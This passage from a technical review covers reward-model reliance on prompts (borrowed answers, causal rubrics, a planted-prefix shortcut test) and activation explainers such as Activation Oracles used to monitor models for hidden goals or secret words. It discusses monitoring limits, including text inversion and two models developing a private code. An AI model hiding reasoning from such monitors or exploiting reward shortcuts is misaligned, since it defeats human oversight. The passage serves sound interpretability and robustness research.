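| Solutions and reward model | No selection | With the problem | Without it | With another problem |
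|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8, Llama scorer of whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8, Llama scorer of single steps | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the problem, the reward models kept 71% to 81% of the benefit of selection. With the wrong problem (last column), the Llama scorers' choices were no better than no selection. A scorer that reads the problem should do this, because it has no good reason to prefer any candidate when all of them are wrong. This suggests that the Llama scorers used the problem when they had it, whereas Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent, with little regard for the question. The solutions still contained most of what these scorers needed, probably because a solution usually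 repeats the problem's numbers. The Skywork model kept about half of its small benefit with the wrong problem, so it seems to have relied on the problem less.

Newer reward models use the prompt in some respects. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) rescored answers after replacing every prompt with the same fixed instruction. On HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the correlation between each prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 without them. Without the prompts, then, the scores barely reflected which prompts had received good answers. The scores still clustered by original prompt, including those from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, so the answers alone carry traces of the prompt that affect the scores without tracking quality.

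Preference pairs also leave part of the prompt's effect unspecified. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt changes none of the differences in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the training loss stays the same. But it matters to a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answers from a large collection of prompts. Training on ratings removes this freedom. For a group of answers to one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts:

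squared error = variance of the errors within the group + (average score − average rating)².

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without the last term and used them to select 30% of a pool of answers. At 1.7 billion parameters, including the term raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.118 points. The model trained without it was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so it would have scored higher on an ordinary ranking benchmark despite being worse at selecting answers from the pool.

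### Borrowing answers from other prompts

To make the prompt matter, Liu and colleagues pair answers with prompts they were not written for. For each training example, they borrow both answers from two other randomly chosen examples and add 14 new comparisons:

- In eight, one answer belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed. The answer that belongs wins, even if people had rejected it in its original pair.
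- In six, both answers are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

The borrowed answers come from two random shuffles of the dataset, so each answer is borrowed twice. Each answer wins four mixed comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Winners and losers therefore have the same average length and contain any given phrase equally often, so only the prompt can show which answer should win.

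Many of these comparisons are easy, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where the model's predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. With the 700,000 original pairs, this gave 2.4 million training examples.

They trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a model ranks two answers correctly. Average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. It rose most on difficult conversations, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers, the average length of their choices fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770. The ties contributed little. Leaving them out slightly lowered one measure of quality and slightly raised another in a test where the reward models helped train a language model.

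The planted-prefix test checks whether a reward model learns to favor answers that start with a particular phrase. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the preferred answers in the original training data, so any answer with the prefix was the preferred one. They trained one reward model on these data alone and another with the borrowed answers added. At test time, they added the prefix to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of newly generated answers and had each model choose the best of 8 or 64.

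If a reward model ignores the prefix, the prefix should be as common among the answers it chooses as among all answers. The model trained with borrowed answers favored the prefix less than the ordinary model did. This is good evidence because the researchers added the prefix themselves and made it independent of answer quality in the test, but it covers only one simple cue.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that their data remove the influence of features that don't depend on the prompt. The proof's conclusion is too strong, because the original pairs still favour longer answers. A scorer could check which answers are on topic, score two off-topic answers as a tie, and fall back on length when both are on topic. A robot policy that follows the instruction only when the lamp is hidden has the same kind of fallback. The data allow the model to fall back on length, although the shorter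 answers in the best-of-64 test suggest that it didn't rely entirely on doing so.

### Rubrics and irrelevant questions

One way to close this gap is to add on-topic pairs of answers that differ in quality. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the qualities that should determine the score, such as factual accuracy. The model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these qualities and tries to keep the rest the same. These pairs are counterfactual examples, much like documents with altered facts.

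A rewrite can change other features by accident. A clearer answer may also be longer, for example, so a scorer could still learn to prefer length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore put the same two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie. A scorer that ignores the question, such as one that relies only on length, gives the answers the same scores under both questions, so it can't fit both the tie and the clearer answer's win under the original question.

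The loss for a tie is

−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT that compare two answers directly. All three used the same original preference data.

| Training data | Average | Difficult conversations | Safety | Reasoning |
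|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| With borrowed answers (RRM) | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| With rubric pairs and irrelevant questions | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The advantage over RRM was smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, at 1.1 points, and accuracy on difficult conversations was about 3 points lower than RRM's. The advantage on the Gemma reward model also fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote the rewrites instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

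Every version with ties did better than rubric pairs alone. Ties with irrelevant questions gave the best RewardBench average. On reWordBench, which rewords or reformats inputs without changing their meaning, the best results came from ties that kept the original question and rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one. This makes sense because these ties teach the scorer to ignore style when both answers are on topic.

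### Predicting the prompt from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the training loss instead of adding comparisons. They first train a small decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. The decoder's squared error, s, should be low when the answer reflects what the user asked for. The decoder trains on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, so features that vary between answers to the same prompt, such as length, do little to help it predict the prompt's representation.

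The researchers tested the decoder on preferred answers and on rewrites that made them longer or more flattering. The decoder's error was lower on the original than on the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. This figure was 79.3% with one answer per prompt and 83.3% with one answer to each of 80,000 different prompts, so several answers per prompt helped more than the same number of answers to different prompts. The error did not separate preferred answers from rejected ones (48.7%), so it does not measure overall quality.

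The reward model then trains with the loss

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂ + k(s₁ − s₂)),

where 1 marks the preferred answer, 2 the rejected one, and k sets the strength of the extra term. If the preferred answer predicts the prompt better, s₁ − s₂ is negative, and the model needs a larger gap between its scores to reach the same loss. If it predicts the prompt worse, a smaller gap is enough.

For Gemma-2-9B-it, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for a version of RRM the researchers adapted to their set-up. For the 2-billion-parameter model, RRM did slightly better on this measure (75.51% against 74.54%).

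Two rewrite tests show the effect on the reward model more directly. The first compared longer and shorter versions of the same answer, where a score of 50% would mean no preference. The ordinary model scored 24.6% and the new one 48.0%. The second paired a long on-topic answer with one that was slightly off topic. The ordinary model chose the on-topic answer 50.0% of the time, the chance rate, and the new model chose it 64.2% of the time. So the training made the model more sensitive to the prompt, but it still chose wrongly in more than a third of the cases in the second test.

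The method can also reward the wrong kind of relevance. A refusal of a harmful request looks off topic, so Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term in the most extreme cases, about 7% of the pairs. Accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one. They also warn that a relevant answer can score well but be factually wrong. An answer that just repeated the question would probably also have a low decoding error.

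### Activation explainers and text inversion

People who oversee a language model can usually read its prompt and output. An activation explainer is most useful to them if it reveals something else, such as a goal that the model does not state. But the activations also encode the text that the model is processing, so an explainer can reconstruct this text and answer from the reconstruction, which is called text inversion. An explainer that does this uses the activations but gives its users no information beyond what they can already see.

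Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether existing benchmarks would reveal this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025). The benchmarks consisted of questions about simple facts related to something in the text, such as a country's currency. One explainer had been fine-tuned on LatentQA, a dataset of questions about activations. Another method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a language model without further training. The researchers compared both with a partial-input baseline, the same language model given the original text and no activations.

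| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer fine-tuned on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Original text, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The baseline matched or beat both methods, so these questions cannot show that an explainer reveals anything beyond the text.

They then trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations. Given the activations of every token, it reconstructed the text with high fidelity. Another language model that saw only these reconstructions averaged 64% on the six Llama tasks, the same as the explainer. Reconstructions from a single token's activation were much less accurate, but still good enough to match Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

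Li and colleagues tested whether explainers can read knowledge that a model has but that is not in the text. They fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, then gave them prompts that mentioned only a person's name and asked the explainer for facts such as the person's country or favourite food. The LatentQA explainer named the right country 72% of the time when names and countries matched in the usual way, 3% when the facts were shuffled among the people, and 0% when the countries were invented. The explainer had apparently guessed from its own knowledge of names.

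When the explainer had learned the invented facts but the target model had not, the explainer still gave those facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each type had at most ten possible values. An explainer can therefore rely on the text or on its own memory when it should be reporting what the target model has learned.

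### How Activation Oracles learn

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a wider range of tasks. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned to take activations in place of some of the words in its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the method adds an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

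h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The added vector keeps the direction of v but has the same length as h, so activations from different layers have a similar effect. The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Hidden instructions.** The oracle answers questions about a system message, such as what tone the assistant should use. These examples come from LatentQA.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** The oracle classifies a text from its activations, for example as positive or negative.
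- **Missing context.** The oracle gets the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after them.

In the missing-context task, the tokens the oracle must predict never overlap with those that supply the activations. Karvonen and colleagues write that the oracle must therefore use information in the activations rather than simply reconstruct the tokens. Repeating those tokens would indeed fail, but the activations also encode earlier text, so the oracle can still reconstruct a passage and continue it as any language model would.

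Their tests are better evidence because the answers exist only in the target model's weights. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Another test used their own version of the invented biographies, with shuffled facts. Open models scored about 5% without training and about 14% with the full training set, while an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%.

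These oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. Their training had not required them to separate a model's hidden knowledge from its text, yet they recovered some of that knowledge. However, they were often wrong and did not express uncertainty.

### Asking about reasoning that has not happened yet

In June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, revised the training data. They thought that many LatentQA questions had answers that were hard to find in the activations, which could teach the oracle to guess or give vague replies. Their new dataset uses the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer:

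1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the whole chain of thought and splits it into an earlier and a later part.
2. It writes a question about the later part. The instructions call for a question that is hard to answer from the earlier text but that the earlier activations could plausibly answer.
3. The oracle receives activations from the earlier part only and learns to answer the question.

For example, the oracle might have to predict which method the model is about to try. If the model has already chosen a method but hasn't written it down, the activations may show the choice before the text does.

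The researchers measured the effect with AObench, a set of tests with scores adjusted for guessing. Replacing LatentQA with the new dataset raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, with the rest of the recipe unchanged. The score reached 0.435 with the full recipe, which also took activations from five neighbouring layers, used text written by the target model for the missing-context task, and doubled the strength of the added activations.

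Part of the gain comes from more specific answers, which AObench also rewards. A more direct test of reliance uses identical tokens from different contexts. For example, the word "therefore" may follow two different arguments, and the oracle should describe the word's activations differently in each case. Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on this test. They also tried rewarding the oracle during reinforcement learning for changing its answer when the activations came from a different context, along with four other criteria. This improved some results and worsened others.

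### Are the activations necessary?

The instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 make the text harder to exploit, but a model may still be able to answer from the text alone. The reasoning so far often suggests what comes next, so a capable language model may predict it. As with Ye and colleagues' image questions, a strong model's judgement can't replace a test of whether another model can answer without the intended input.

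Bauer and colleagues ran one such control early in their project. They trained a model on the same task with the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well. They don't consider this strong evidence because they were unsure of the result. If it held up, they write, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains certain information, but they would be no better than text for monitoring a model. On a different task, an oracle with activations from 50 tokens was better at explaining why a model was about to change its line of reasoning than the target model was with the full text. However, the oracle had an advantage in that comparison because the target model had no special training.

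Another reason text can be enough is that a fixed model's input text completely determines its activations. For someone who has the text and can run the model, the activations add no information about any answer, just as an instruction adds none when the scene already reveals it. Because an oracle is a copy of the target model, a text-only version could in principle compute much the same activations itself. Activations can still make an answer easier to extract, and V-usable information measures that ease.

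This changes when the target model varies. In the secret-word test, the same prompt can go to any of 20 models, each with a different secret word. If each model is equally likely, the text gives no information about which word is right, and the activations can provide at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits. Each design rules out some shortcuts but leaves others.

| Design | What it rules out | What can still work |
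|---|---|---|
| Predict tokens outside the supplied span | Repeating the tokens in the span | Reconstructing the text and continuing it |
| Ask about later reasoning | Finding the answer in the earlier text | Predicting it from the earlier text |
| Use the same tokens in different contexts | Relying on those tokens alone | Reconstructing the earlier context |
| Use models with different hidden facts | Answering from the text alone | Recalling the facts, if the explainer has learned them |

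Only the last design makes the activations necessary in the strict sense, and Karvonen and colleagues used it for testing, not training.

### Making text inversion explicit

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) uses text inversion deliberately. An inverter reconstructs a text from the activation of its last token, without seeing any question. A separate, unchanged language model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. A user can read the reconstruction and see whether an error came from the inverter or from the model that answered.

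The inverter first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. The researchers then sample several reconstructions of each text and train the inverter to make the better ones more likely. The reward combines scores for how well each reconstruction preserves the gist, details, and names and numbers. With a small Qwen3-4B inverter reading activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this training raised the combined score for gist and detail questions from 0.389 to 0.624. The LatentQA explainer scored 0.475 and the Activation Oracle 0.423.

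These scores may overstate the improvement because the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the training rewards and graded the test answers. The reconstructions also became repetitive. The share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

"Faithful" here means faithful to the source text. The training reward gives no credit for reporting something the target model inferred that isn't in the text. So the method can reduce invented details, but it doesn't address the concern that an explainer reveals only what is in the text.

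Anthropic's natural language autoencoders train on the activations themselves. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, so a good description has to carry information about it. Nobody has to write questions and answers for this stage. Bauer and colleagues expect this method to become a better first stage of training for Activation Oracles than predicting missing text. They note that the autoencoders still used LatentQA when learning to answer questions, and suggest replacing it with questions like their own.

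Zhao and colleagues caution that a good reconstruction does not confirm each claim in the description, because the rebuilt activation may reflect only the description's gist, or the two models may develop a private code. Text inversion is also possible: the text determines the activation, so a description that quoted the whole text would in principle be enough to rebuild it, without revealing any information in the model that was not already in the text.
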